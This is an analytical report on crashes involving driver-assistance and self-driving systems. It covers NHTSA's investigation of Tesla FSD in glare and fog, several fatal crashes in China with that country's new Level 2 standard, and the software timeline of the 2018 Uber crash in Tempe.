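The police did not charge Stock, because the sun had been in his eyes. They said glare had also contributed to the earlier collision. The blog post objects that a driver who cannot see has to slow down, and adds that the crash record faulted Stock for driving too fast for the conditions.

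Glare is a problem for any Level 2 system because it can affect the car's cameras and the driver's eyes at the same time. Suppose the software and the driver each miss a stopped car once in 100 times. Both would miss it once in 10,000 times if they failed independently, but once in 100 times if every miss came from low sun that blinded both at once. In that second case, the driver adds no protection. The best chance of avoiding the Rimrock crash was to slow down before the stopped cars became visible, which either the driver or the software could have done.

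### What degradation detection is supposed to do

Tesla has a function for recognising situations such as glare, fog and dust. NHTSA calls it the degradation detection system. Tesla developed the system when the company began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021. Tesla has not published the design, but the questions in NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a July 2 letter to the company, indicate the main steps.

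The car first tries to restore visibility. Wipers can clear rain, headlights can light a dark road, and a change in camera exposure can compensate for some bright light. NHTSA counts visibility as reduced only when the car cannot clear the obstruction and the software can no longer properly classify objects or the path ahead.

The software has to detect when its images have become unreliable. This is difficult because an empty road and a road hidden by glare can both produce an empty list of objects. Each pixel in a camera has a maximum reading. When sunlight pushes pixels to that maximum, a white car and the road beside it give the same value, and no amount of training can enable the software to recover the car from those pixels.

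Fog removes detail more gradually, because contrast falls exponentially with distance. Meteorologists define visibility as roughly the distance at which 5% of an object's contrast remains. In fog with 100 metres of visibility, a car 50 metres away keeps about 22% of its contrast. At 65 mph, under the assumptions used for Williston, a driver needs about 98 metres to stop, and a car that far away keeps only about 5%.

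Tesla has used at least two components to check for bad images, the "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and the "Vision Failsafe Ranker". NHTSA asked how many examples of fog, glare and dust their training data contained and what score triggers them, so both are evidently learned classifiers. They can therefore miss a kind of glare that was scarce in their own training data.

Once the software detects a problem, it has to warn the driver and decide whether to keep driving or hand over control. Under the same assumptions, a driver at 65 mph would need the warning at least 3.4 seconds before reaching an obstacle to stop in time. A forward collision warning can wait until the software detects the obstacle, but a degradation warning has to come earlier, based on image quality alone, because the camera may not be showing the obstacle.

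### From four crashes to nine

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, on October 17, 2024. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes, including the one in Rimrock, and covers about 2.4 million cars. At that stage, the agency was investigating broadly whether FSD could detect reduced visibility and respond appropriately.

On March 18, 2026, NHTSA upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, EA26002, covering an estimated 3,203,754 cars. The count had risen to nine crashes, with one death and one injury, and investigators planned to examine six more recent incidents. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the NHTSA document that opened the new phase, also described the alleged defect more specifically, as the degradation detection system's failure "to detect a degraded state and to warn the driver appropriately".

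In the crashes that investigators reviewed, FSD did not detect "common roadway conditions" that impaired the cameras, or did not alert the driver, until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed additional crashes in similar conditions, where FSD either did not detect that the cameras were impaired or warned the driver too late to react. In each of these additional crashes, FSD also lost track of or never detected a lead vehicle in its path.

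NHTSA did not say which failure occurred in which crash, though the two call for different remedies. If the software never detected that its images were bad, it needs a better detector. If it detected the problem but delayed the warning, Tesla could lower the warning threshold without retraining anything. Public records are little help because nearly all of the 55 documents in the investigation's file were either fully redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction, according to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*. There may also have been more than nine crashes, since Tesla told the agency that gaps in its data and labelling had kept it from identifying them consistently.

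### Tesla's fixes

Tesla began developing an update to the detection system on June 28, 2024, the day after it reported the Rimrock crash to NHTSA. The company's own analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes, though not necessarily prevented them, if the cars had been running it. The analysis implies that the update would have made no difference in the other six. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

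Tesla has also tried to improve the images. In April 2025 it announced a "direct photon-counting" capability that it said eliminated the degradation from glare. The announcement is described in NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the document that closed the first phase. The name suggests that the software works from the camera's raw light readings instead of a processed picture. That could preserve detail in bright areas, but not where the sensor has reached its maximum. NHTSA has asked Tesla for a technical description and test results. A year after the announcement, Tesla executives said that the company had changed the cameras on older cars, according to TTNews' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona*.

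In 2024, Tesla also made its "FSD Degraded" alert less noticeable by changing it from red to yellow and removing its chime. NHTSA has asked why Tesla made these changes and whether it tested their effect on drivers' ability to respond.

Drivers may fail to respond to glare warnings because they get too many of them. Suppose glare hides a stopped vehicle on one in 10,000 drives into low sun. If the system correctly reports glare on all 10,000 drives, 9,999 of the warnings will have no visible consequence, and drivers will learn to ignore them. A driver squinting at the road is also likely to miss a silent yellow message on a screen. Having the car slow down whenever its cameras' view degrades would avoid relying on the message, but it would annoy the drivers behind.

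### Cameras alone or cameras with radar

Radar would give the car information that sunlight does not affect. Its waves are about 4 millimetres long, hundreds of times the width of a typical fog droplet, so they pass through fog with little loss. Lidar uses light, which fog and dust scatter, so Carscoops is too generous in making a similar claim for it. Lidar does supply its own light, which helps against glare. Nearly all of Tesla's competitors in autonomous driving use both radar and lidar alongside cameras, according to the Associated Press.

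Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, argues that people drive using only their eyes, so cars should be able to drive using only cameras. He also says that relying on cameras and AI will let Tesla expand its robotaxi service faster than rivals that map roads and hazards in detail, according to Reuters' *Tesla’s AI trainers reveal major gaps in its self-driving tech*. Former employees told Reuters that Tesla had itself relied on laborious route mapping for its public demonstrations.

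Musk's technical argument against radar is that it can conflict with the cameras. In messages to Fred Lambert, the editor of Electrek, he wrote that Tesla's vision software had become so good that adding radar "actually reduces signal/noise". If the radar detects a stationary object and the camera shows a clear road, the software has to choose which to rely on. Relying on the radar may mean braking for a bridge, and always relying on the camera makes the radar useless. Musk conceded to Lambert that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision", but said no such radar existed.

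Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) disputes this last point, saying that high-resolution radar was already available then and is now common. It adds that before the change, Tesla engineers reportedly warned Musk that rain or sun could blind the cameras and cause crashes.

The comparison with human eyesight is weakest in glare, fog and dust. At Rimrock, glare contributed to the earlier collision and then kept Stock from seeing the stopped cars, so a camera that only matched human eyes would have had trouble too. The complaint that radar adds noise is more reasonable. But according to *Tesla Phantom Braking Investigation Closed by Feds*, reports of phantom braking, though inflated by publicity, increased after Tesla dropped radar. If radar had mainly been adding noise, one would expect fewer reports.

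Restoring the old radar might not have saved Story, however. She was standing near a stopped SUV, and radar-equipped Teslas had already hit stopped vehicles in good visibility, as at Culver City. Radar would probably have helped more in fog with a moving car ahead, because radar can track a moving car by its speed. A high-resolution radar that measures height could do better with stopped vehicles, but the software would still have to detect when the camera's picture is bad and rely on the radar instead.

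### "Radar Saves Us"

During the preliminary evaluation, Tesla gave NHTSA an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". In its July letter, NHTSA requested the related emails, meeting notes, safety assessments and test records, and asked Tesla to explain how the document relates to any design changes. The agency called the document "particularly relevant" to changes in the degradation detection system and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of detecting objects by vision alone.

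Electrek acknowledges that the document's contents are unknown but thinks it "almost certainly" contains an analysis showing that radar catches situations cameras miss. If so, the document could help show that Tesla knew of a safety gap and of a way to close it. Electrek's reading is plausible, but a title is weak evidence, and the document could be anything from a formal safety study to one engineer's case for keeping radar. NHTSA's description is stronger evidence because the agency has the document, but it supports only the narrower conclusion that the document is relevant to the limits of cameras.

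The letter also asks Tesla whether 15 public statements by the company and Musk are accurate. In one, Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, Musk wrote that it "can operate in all conditions", in reply to a post saying that it struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight. Tesla also claimed that FSD could react safely to any strange scenario, "no matter how rare", because of its fleet's enormous mileage. A fleet of that size drives in low sun every day, but the mileage helps only if Tesla identifies the relevant footage, trains on it, and gets the car to respond when the cameras cannot show the road.

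Tesla's answers were due on August 12, 2026. By early October, neither Tesla nor NHTSA appeared to have published them, and NHTSA did not appear to have announced a recall or closed the case. Earlier that year, Tesla had settled the lawsuit brought by Story's daughter, on undisclosed terms.

On September 3, Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin, Texas, in the Cybercab, a robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals. The car relies only on cameras to drive, according to Asianet Newsable's *TSLA Edges Lower After Regulator Asks If Wheel-Less Cybercab Can Be Driven*. NHTSA opened an audit the same day, but the agency's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) concerns how Tesla certified the car under federal safety standards and does not mention glare or fog.

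A Cybercab has no driver to warn, so when its cameras degrade it has to slow down or stop by itself. To do that, its software must distinguish an empty road from a road it cannot see. A car that could do this at Rimrock could have slowed for the glare even without recognising the 4Runner or the woman beside it.

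## Driver-assistance crashes on Chinese roads, 2016 to 2025

On January 20, 2016, 108 days before the Williston crash, a Tesla Model S hit the back of a road sweeper on an expressway near Handan, in northern China's Hebei province. The crash killed the driver, 23-year-old Gao Yaning, whose death is the earliest known in a car on Autopilot. It drew wide attention only in September, when the state broadcaster CCTV reported that his father was suing Tesla. By then, NHTSA had been investigating Autopilot for three months.

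Similar questions arose after three later crashes in China, which involved a NIO in Fujian in 2021, an XPeng in Ningbo in 2022 and a Xiaomi in Anhui in 2025. No Chinese agency appears to have published a technical report on any of the four. Most of the evidence comes from carmakers, families and short police statements to the press, so we usually know what the car hit but seldom what its software detected.

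### Handan and the missing log

Gao was driving his father's Tesla in the left lane, behind another car. Dash-camera video shows the sweeper partly blocking that lane from the left shoulder, with its warning lights flashing. The car in front moved right to avoid the sweeper, and the Tesla drove into the sweeper. This sequence, called a cut-out, also occurred in the Culver City crash two years later.

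Investigators could read the car's data after the Culver City crash. After the Handan crash, according to Fortune (2016), Tesla said it had "no way of knowing" whether Autopilot was on because the wrecked car could not transmit its log to the company. The police held Gao mainly liable for the collision, according to a report in the AI Incident Database.

His father, Gao Jubin, sued Tesla and the dealer in Beijing for 10,000 yuan (about $1,500), which China Daily (2016) described as a nominal sum. The family accused Tesla of overstating what Autopilot could do. At the first hearing, on September 20, the father asked for an investigation into whether Autopilot had been on, according to *China court hears case over Tesla fatal crash* (2016), an AFP news report.

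Tesla confirmed that Autopilot was engaged, according to ecns.cn's *Tesla confirms 'Autopilot' engaged in fatal crash in China* (2018), which cited CCTV. Confirmation took two years, whereas after the Williston crash the NTSB could tell from the stored data that Autopilot was engaged. No judgment in the lawsuit appears to be public.

The confirmation did not explain why the car failed to brake. Jalopnik's *Two Years On, A Father Is Still Fighting Tesla Over Autopilot* reports that Tesla said the sweeper "was visible for nearly 20 seconds" and that Gao, the driver, took no action. That is about twice as long as the longest estimate for Williston, and ample time for an attentive driver to slow down. The camera may have had a clear view for much less time, though, because the car in front could have hidden some or all of the sweeper for part of the approach.

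The Handan crash was also a different kind of failure from the Williston crash, because Gao's car hit the rear of a vehicle in its own lane. Braking systems of the time were meant to prevent such collisions, although they were known to handle stationary vehicles poorly. The published evidence is not enough to determine whether the software failed to detect the sweeper, discarded it as a stationary object or placed it outside the lane.

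### A maintenance vehicle in Fujian

On August 12, 2021, at about 2 p.m., a NIO ES8 hit a highway maintenance vehicle on the Shenhai Expressway in Putian, Fujian province. The crash killed the driver, Lin Wenqin, 31, who had founded several restaurant chains. His company said in an obituary that the car had been using Navigate on Pilot (NOP), NIO's navigation-guided highway assistance.

The ES8 had far more sensors than the Handan Tesla, but extra radars alone do not solve the problem of stationary objects. InsideEVs' *Nio Shares Drop After Fatal Crash Involving ES8 On Nio Pilot* lists a three-lens forward camera, four surround cameras, five radars, twelve ultrasonic sensors and a newer Mobileye chip, the EyeQ4.

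NIO publicly replied that NOP "is not the same as autonomous driving" and promised to share the results of the investigation, according to Pandaily's *Nio ES8 Driver Dies While Driving with NOP Pilot*. The company put responsibility on the driver without explaining whether NOP could detect a stopped maintenance vehicle. Zhang Kangkang, of the Tsingyan Huake Institute of New Energy, told a Chinese news outlet that NOP might not brake in time for a stationary obstacle, as CnEVPost (2021) reported. His warning fits what is known about such systems, but he was commenting from outside and had no data from the car.

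Lin's family accused NIO of deleting logs after the crash, and NIO denied it, according to InsideEVs. A friend of Lin's said drink and drugs had been ruled out, but the police had not announced a cause when *悲剧再现!31岁知名企业家不幸去世…* (2021), a Chinese news report from 环球网, appeared three days after the crash. TechNode (2021) described the death as the first known in a NIO using the company's driver assistance, and wrote that NIO faced accusations of overselling the system.

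### A breakdown in Ningbo

On August 10, 2022, an XPeng P7 hit a broken-down car on an elevated road in Ningbo, eastern China. The collision killed the broken-down car's driver, who was putting out cones behind it. The most detailed account is a Chinese television report by 看看新闻Knews. The XPeng's driver said he had switched on Lane Centering Control (LCC) and set the speed to the limit of 80 km/h. He admitted that his attention had wandered, and said the car gave no warning and did not slow down.

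An XPeng customer-service agent told the broadcaster that LCC was a comfort function meant to help the driver stay in the centre of the lane. But the driver was complaining about the lack of warning and braking, which other functions normally provide. The agent added that XPeng could not analyse the crash because the police had the car. A police officer said investigators could not yet confirm whether LCC had played a part.

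The XPeng's path was also uncertain. Sixth Tone's *Fatal Car Crash Sparks Safety Concerns Over Autonomous Driving* (2022) places the stopped car in the same lane as the XPeng. The television report says a widely shared video showed the XPeng suddenly changing lanes into the stopped car. A sudden lane change would have brought the stopped car into the XPeng's path late, giving a warning system that monitors only the XPeng's own lane less time to react. Otherwise, the driver and the software had the whole approach to react. At 80 km/h, under the assumptions used for Williston, a driver needs about 65 metres to stop.

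An earlier XPeng crash in Hunan resembles the ones in Taiwan and Fontana. The car had travelled more than 10 kilometres on a highway with adaptive cruise control and LCC on when it hit an overturned vehicle. The XPeng's owner said that the car gave no alarm and that the brakes did not respond when he pressed the pedal. His dash camera recorded the car accelerating just before impact. XPeng attributed the crash to his failure to watch the road and take over in time, according to Pandaily's *XPeng Responds to Hunan Car Crash Involving Automatic Driving Functions*. The Tesla at Culver City also accelerated towards a stationary vehicle, after the car ahead changed lanes, but no public data show whether the XPeng had been following another car.

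### The Xiaomi SU7 in a work zone

The crash that most changed the debate in China involved a Xiaomi SU7, the first car from a company best known for phones. On the night of March 29, 2025, three young women were travelling in the car from Wuhan into Anhui province to take a public-sector job exam. Roadworks had closed part of the Dezhou–Shangrao Expressway and diverted traffic onto the opposite side of the road. The SU7 hit a concrete barrier at the crossover and caught fire, and all three women died.

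Xiaomi gave the car's data to the police and published a summary. The first two entries in the timeline below come from Webull's repost, *Xiaomi (01810) announces details of the “SU7 high-speed collision and explosion accident*, and the steering and braking figures come from Carscoops. NOA (Navigate on Autopilot) is Xiaomi's highway assistance system, which handles speed, lane changes and ramps.

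| Time | Xiaomi's account |
|---|---|
| 22:27:17 | NOA comes on; speed 116 km/h |
| 22:28:17 | Mild distraction alarm |
| 22:44:24 | Car warns of an obstacle ahead and begins to brake |
| 22:44:25 | Driver takes over, steers 22.06 degrees left, brake at 31% |
| 22:44:26 | Driver steers 1.06 degrees right, brake at 38% |
| 22:44:26 to 22:44:28 | Car hits the barrier; last reported speed 97 km/h |

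So two to four seconds passed between the warning and the impact. The SU7 slowed from 116 km/h to 97 km/h in that time, so it travelled about 60 metres after the warning if it had two seconds, and about 120 metres if it had four. Under the assumptions used for Williston, a driver at 116 km/h needs about 115 metres to stop. A driver who learned of the barrier only from the warning could have stopped in time only if the four-second estimate is right, and then only barely.

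The driver took over after about one second, faster than those assumptions allow. She then had one to three seconds, or very roughly 30 to 90 metres, before the barrier. Braking at 0.8 g from that moment would have stopped the car in 66 metres. If only 30 metres were left, the car would still have hit the barrier at about 85 km/h. It slowed at an average of only 0.13 to 0.27 g. Surprised drivers do not always brake at full force in the first second, and she was also trying to steer around the barrier.

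The software did more here than at Williston or in the Ford crashes. It registered an obstacle, warned the driver and started to slow the car, but too late. The published timeline doesn't show when and at what distance the cameras first picked up the closure, or how the software classified it, so the cause of the delay is as unclear as it was at Fontana.

Xiaomi disclosed that its automatic emergency braking (AEB) did not respond to cones, water-filled barriers, stones or animals, according to *小米SU7事故后* (2025), an article in Southern Metropolis Daily (南方都市报). Road crews often use cones and water-filled barriers to close a lane, so the design excluded much of what a car meets first in a work zone. Xiaomi's list does not name concrete barriers, and it is unclear whether AEB should have responded to the one the car hit. The car also reportedly lacked lidar, a detail that China EV Home attributes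 to leaked chat messages from a man who said he was a victim's boyfriend.

Authorities in Tongling, the city that handled the case, set up a special investigation team, Jiemian News reported. As of early October 2026, no official report appears to have been published, so the company's summary is still the main public evidence.

The one-second takeover also exposed a gap in the rules. Industry figures told Southern Metropolis Daily that the driver remains responsible when using a Level 2 system, but that no regulation settled who is liable when the system asks the driver to take over and the driver does not respond in time. One expert wanted carmakers to upload braking and takeover records automatically and a third party to hold them, so that investigators would not depend on the manufacturer.

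### A recall for "rare extreme scenarios"

On September 19, 2025, China's State Administration for Market Regulation announced that Xiaomi would recall 116,887 standard-version SU7s built between February 2024 and August 2025. That was nearly a third of the SU7s delivered, according to *Xiaomi Auto to Recall Third of Delivered SU7 Amid ADAS Safety Risks* (Wu, 2025). As with Tesla's Autopilot recall, the remedy was an over-the-air software update.

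The defect was in the highway assistance. Jiemian News' *Xiaomi recalls 116,887 SU7 EVs over highway assist safety risk* translates it as inadequate recognition, warning or handling in "rare extreme scenarios", which raises the risk of a collision if the driver does not intervene. CarNewsChina's *Xiaomi recalls 116,887 SU7 Standard Edition electric vehicles over autopilot safety concerns* (2025) translates the quoted phrase as "extremely unusual road scenarios". Neither gives an example, so it is uncertain whether the notice covers a closed lane at night.

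If the recall notice covers the Anhui crash, "rare" is a questionable word, because roadworks are routine on expressways. A concrete barrier at a crossover in the dark may have been scarce in Xiaomi's training data, but the notice does not establish that. The condition about drivers also fits the crash poorly, since the driver intervened within about a second and still hit the barrier at close to 97 km/h.

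Xiaomi's recall nevertheless went further in one respect than Tesla's, which addressed driver engagement and not detection. Under the Chinese notice, poor recognition and handling of a scene counts as a defect in itself, even in a Level 2 system. Xiaomi does not appear to have published test results from before and after the update, so outsiders cannot tell how much it improved recognition or handling.

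### Thirty-six cars on a closed highway

In July 2025, the Chinese car media outlet Dongchedi tested how 36 car models handled such hazards with driver assistance on. It closed a section of real highway and staged six situations. Visor reports that the cars travelled at around 120 km/h and made 216 runs, one per model in each situation.

Most of the cars did poorly, according to Electrek's *Chinese real-world self-driving test* (2025). A Tesla Model 3 and a Tesla Model X did best, with five passes out of six each. Mezha, relaying an auto blogger's summary, noted that these camera-only cars had beaten Chinese models with lidar. Electrek's *Tesla tops 2nd Chinese self-driving test, with deadly results from some brands* reported that Tesla came first again when Dongchedi ran a second test on city scenes.

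One run per situation is too few to rank the cars with much confidence. If all 36 cars were equally good and each had an even chance of passing any one situation, about four would still pass at least five out of six by luck. Luck is a less likely explanation for Tesla's lead, because Tesla made the two best cars and also led the second test. But the highway test is much better evidence that many current systems fail in staged hazards than that any particular model is safer than another.

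The results don't give a crash rate either, because the testers chose dangerous situations on purpose. A car that fails half of them might meet one only every few years. The tests show that having lidar does not guarantee a good response, but they don't show that cameras are sufficient in the glare and fog that NHTSA is investigating.

### China's mandatory Level 2 standard

China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology began work on a mandatory standard for Level 2 systems in 2024, before the SU7 crash, and published a draft in September 2025, two days before the recall. The final version, GB 47955-2026, will take effect on January 1, 2027, according to Gasgoo's *China issues safety requirements for combined ADAS systems in intelligent connected vehicles* (2026). The standard covers single-lane, multi-lane and navigation-guided systems such as NOA and NOP. About 70% of new passenger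 cars sold in China in 2026 have some combined driver assistance, and more than 30% have navigation-guided systems.

Li (2026) reported in *National Standard for Combined Driver Assistance Systems Released* that the issued standard sets requirements for functions, data recording, the driver interface, manuals and user training. The drafts give more detail, though the ministry may have changed some of it in the final text.

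Li (2025), in *Draft standards for driver assistance tech a milestone*, describes a rule close to what the NTSB asked for after Williston. Carmakers would have to state the speeds and road types a system is designed for, and the system could not be activated outside them. The car would also have to detect when the driver's hands leave the wheel and when their eyes leave the road. After repeated lapses, it would lock the driver out of the system for at least 30 minutes.

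The April 2026 draft required hands-on monitoring at all times, even on highways, where United Nations rules allow some flexibility, according to *China Proposes Tougher L2 Safety Rules and Globalizes L3 Data Recording Standard* (2026) by SESEC, which follows Chinese standards for European industry. On that reading, the draft would not allow a hands-free mode like Ford's.

Limiting these systems to certain types of road would probably not have prevented the four Chinese crashes, which happened on expressways and an elevated urban road, where carmakers intend the systems to work. Better driver monitoring might have helped at Handan, if Tesla is right that the sweeper was in view for so long, and in Ningbo, where the driver admitted that he was not paying attention. Whether it would have helped in Anhui depends on when the barrier became visible, which nobody has published.

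The performance tests matter more for a scene like the one in Anhui. The September 2025 draft called for 46 track-test items, 72 hours of driving on public roads and functional-safety tests that included 22 scenarios, according to the Chinese financial site Finet. Even at a constant 100 km/h, a car would cover only 7,200 kilometres, or about 4,500 miles, in 72 hours. In the earlier invented example of a car that meets an odd scene every 10,000 miles, the car would have about a 36% chance of meeting at least one over that distance. The track tests therefore have to cover most of the unusual scenes, and carmakers will know in advance which ones to prepare for.

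Preparing for a known test can still produce useful improvements. In trials shown on CCTV in December 2025, a car travelling at 90 km/h changed lanes by itself when it met roadworks. It also braked smoothly to a stop for an oncoming vehicle. 央视新闻's *安全再升级 汽车领域多项国标将实施* (2025) describes these as trials ahead of the new standards. The industry and its main research centre ran them as demonstrations, so they show that at least one car can handle roadworks under test conditions, but not how reliably.

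Under the April draft, newly approved models would have to comply 13 months after the standard takes effect, and models already on sale would have to comply after 25 months, according to Gasgoo's *Draft for Approval of Mandatory National Standard*. If the final text kept that timetable, the deadlines would fall in February 2028 and February 2029. A separate standard will make AEB compulsory on light vehicles in 2028, EVMagz reported.

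Other Chinese authorities have acted on the problem of missing data. On September 7, 2026, the Supreme People's Court issued an opinion that lets courts order carmakers to hand over true and complete driver-assistance records when needed to determine the cause of a crash. It also preserves claims against a manufacturer when driver fault and a vehicle defect both contributed. In August, four government agencies had begun a year-long campaign to check, among other things, whether carmakers test driver assistance adequately, market it accurately and keep complete logs. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026) describes both measures, though its compiler developed the guide with language models and warns that it is not authoritative. If courts had been able to order such records in 2016 and had done so, and if the car's log had survived, Gao's father might have had an answer about Autopilot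 sooner.

### Which of these scenes are Chinese?

Road sweepers working beside expressway medians may be more common in China than in the United States, although no published count confirms this. For the software, the location matters less than whether the vehicle is stationary or very slow and partly in the lane. The maintenance vehicle in Fujian and the crash attenuator truck that a Tesla hit in the United States were similar obstacles. A camera system trained mainly on American trucks might have trouble with the shape of a Chinese sweeper, but that would not explain why Teslas also hit American fire engines.

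In the Ningbo crash, a car had broken down in a traffic lane and its driver was standing behind it. This could have happened almost anywhere, and people died in the same circumstances in Philadelphia and at Rimrock.

The Anhui crash involved a type of diversion used in many countries, in which road crews close one side of a highway and send its traffic across the median. The signs, markings and barriers differ from place to place, and temporary ones can contradict both the permanent lane lines and the car's map. A system trained on one country's work zones might therefore do worse in another's because of distribution shift. But unfamiliarity with foreign layouts probably doesn't explain this crash, since Xiaomi is a Chinese company that developed the SU7 for Chinese roads.

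SESEC writes that the April draft added tests for Chinese road conditions, such as construction zones, children and motorcyclists. All three are common around the world, but how they look and how often cars encounter them probably differ in China.

*我曾信任系统,直到它操控着车撞向石墩* (2025), an article from the Shanghai news site 上观新闻, describes an incident involving Kang Lin, a professional tester. He was travelling at 90 km/h on an elevated road between Shanghai and Changzhou when the car approached an illuminated sign meant to show the Chinese character for "slow". Most of the character had fallen off, leaving a ring of flashing red lights. The software mistook it for a red traffic light and braked hard. Kang had seen the sign from a distance and guessed what would happen, so his foot was already over the accelerator, and he overrode the braking before anyone hit him from behind.

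## The 2018 Uber crash: a pedestrian walking a bicycle across the road

At 9:58 p.m. on Sunday, March 18, 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue. KPBS (2019) identified her as Elaine Herzberg. The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was driving itself, and an Uber employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

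Herzberg was walking from the central median towards the right-hand side of the road, as seen from the car. The car was in the right lane at about 44 mph, just under the speed limit. The road was dry and had working street lights. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 350 feet away. The car hit her at 39 mph, having slowed only because it was about to turn right at the next junction.

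### What the software recorded

Uber gave investigators the software's record of how it had labelled Herzberg and where it had predicted she would go. The public accounts of most of the crashes described so far include no such record. Each label and prediction in the table applied until the next one replaced it.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | In the car's way? |
|---|---|---|---|
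| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None | No |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Static | No |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static | No |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left | No |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between static and along the left lane | No |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static | No |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | No |
| 1.5 | Other | Static | Partly |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane | Fully; software recognises an emergency |
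| 0.2 | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane | Fully; alert sounds |

The software never labelled her a pedestrian. The radar first registered her as a vehicle, and 0.4 seconds later the lidar gave its first label, "unknown object". Early coverage of the NTSB's preliminary findings, such as ISHN's *Self-driving Uber had six seconds to avoid fatal collision*, reported the lidar's label as the first.

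### Lost history and assumed goals

Each time Uber's software changed the object's label, it stopped using the object's past positions to predict its path, as in the earlier example of the loose horse.

The radar had estimated Herzberg's speed when it first detected her. When the lidar detected her, the software treated her as a new object with no history and could not determine her speed. It labelled her "other" and assigned no goal to objects with that label, so it predicted that she would stay where she was, in the turn lanes to the car's left. A second later it relabelled her a vehicle and lost her history again. After 0.3 seconds with that label, it applied the usual goal for a vehicle and predicted that she would travel up the road alongside the car. The label then switched back and forth for about a second, and each switch returned the prediction to "static".

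Judging by the lane widths, Herzberg walked about 30 feet in those 5.6 seconds, or a little over 5 feet a second. Extending a straight line through her positions in the first second or so would have put her in the car's lane at about the time the car got there. The software could have made that prediction without classifying her, as long as it kept her earlier positions.

Lost history explains only part of the failure. The "bicycle" label lasted 1.1 seconds, from 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact. Herzberg must have moved about 6 feet sideways in that time, but the software kept predicting that the bicycle would follow the left lane. It seems to have given more weight to the assumed goal than to the observed movement. This is an inference, because the NTSB notes that path prediction involved many factors beyond those in its timeline.

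That second was probably the software's last good chance to stop the car in time. At 2.5 seconds before impact, the car was nearly 160 feet away and could have stopped in about 138 feet, even within Uber's braking limits.

The static prediction also led the software to plan to steer the wrong way. At 1.5 seconds before impact, when Herzberg was partly in the car's lane and labelled "other", the software planned to pass her on the right. She was walking to the right, so within 0.3 seconds the plan had become impossible.

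### The last 1.2 seconds

The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before the impact. By then, avoiding it would have required harder braking than Uber allowed, so the software began the one-second pause meant to guard against false alarms. Uber expected the operator to recognise a real emergency and take over. But the software did not alert her until the pause ended, when the car was about 12 feet from Herzberg.

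Rough estimates suggest that the pause mattered less than Uber's limit on how quickly braking could build up. The car was about 73 feet from the point of impact when the pause began. If it had started braking immediately, but within the limit of 5 metres per second cubed, it would still have hit Herzberg at roughly 35 mph. After the crash, Uber raised the limit to 20 metres per second cubed, which would have reduced the impact speed to about 23 mph. Police found that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, which would have stopped it in about 68 feet, just short of her. These estimates ignore any delay in the brakes.

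After the pause, the software planned only a gradual slowdown, because the maximum braking it was allowed to use could no longer prevent the collision. The pedestrian might still have survived a slower impact. The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing a manoeuvre could be reasonable in a developmental system, but objected to combining the pause with a design that did not brake hard when braking could only make a crash less severe.

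Uber later removed the pause and let the car brake hard to make a crash less severe. The company reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, a much easier setting than a 45 mph road.

### The brakes Uber switched off

The Volvo had its own forward collision warning (FCW) and automatic emergency braking (AEB), which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Both systems switched off automatically whenever Uber's system was driving. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical document from the investigation's public files, gives two reasons. Volvo's radar and Uber's used the same frequencies and could have misread each other's signals, and the brake module had no way to choose between conflicting commands from the two systems.

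Volvo simulated how its system would have responded, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The warning came 2.5 seconds before impact and the braking 1.4 seconds before. The car slowed enough for her to walk clear in 17 of the 20 variations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

Volvo was testing its own product and assumed the sensors worked perfectly. The pedestrian function was also designed for speeds up to 43 mph, and the Uber car was going about that fast when the brakes would have come on. Thatcham Research, a British car-safety organisation, provided better evidence by recreating the crash on a closed track with a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. A standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

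So a system already on sale could handle a person pushing a bicycle across the road, at least in tests. After the crash, Uber's internal audit recommended an independent system that would brake automatically in common emergencies, according to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*. Uber already had such a system from Volvo, and by December 2018 it had moved its own radars to another frequency and worked out with Volvo which system's braking command would take priority, so that Volvo's system and Uber's could run together.

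### The operator as the only backstop

Only the operator could make an emergency stop, because Volvo's automatic braking was off and Uber's software was suppressing its own. She had been streaming a television show on her phone throughout the trip. A camera inside the car showed her looking down towards the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down again 6 seconds before the impact and looked up 5 seconds later. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg and braked only after the impact.

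A driver may have been able to see Herzberg well before she appears in the car's video, about 2 seconds before impact. Investigators who visited the road at night found it much better lit than it looks in the video. In a police test, an officer driving at 5 mph could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet. The officer knew what to look for, but that is almost twice the distance between the car and Herzberg when its system first detected her.

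The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and start braking. This estimate seems cautious because it requires full braking by about 2 seconds before impact. A car braking at 0.92 g from 44 mph stops in about 70 feet, which it would cover in just over a second without braking.

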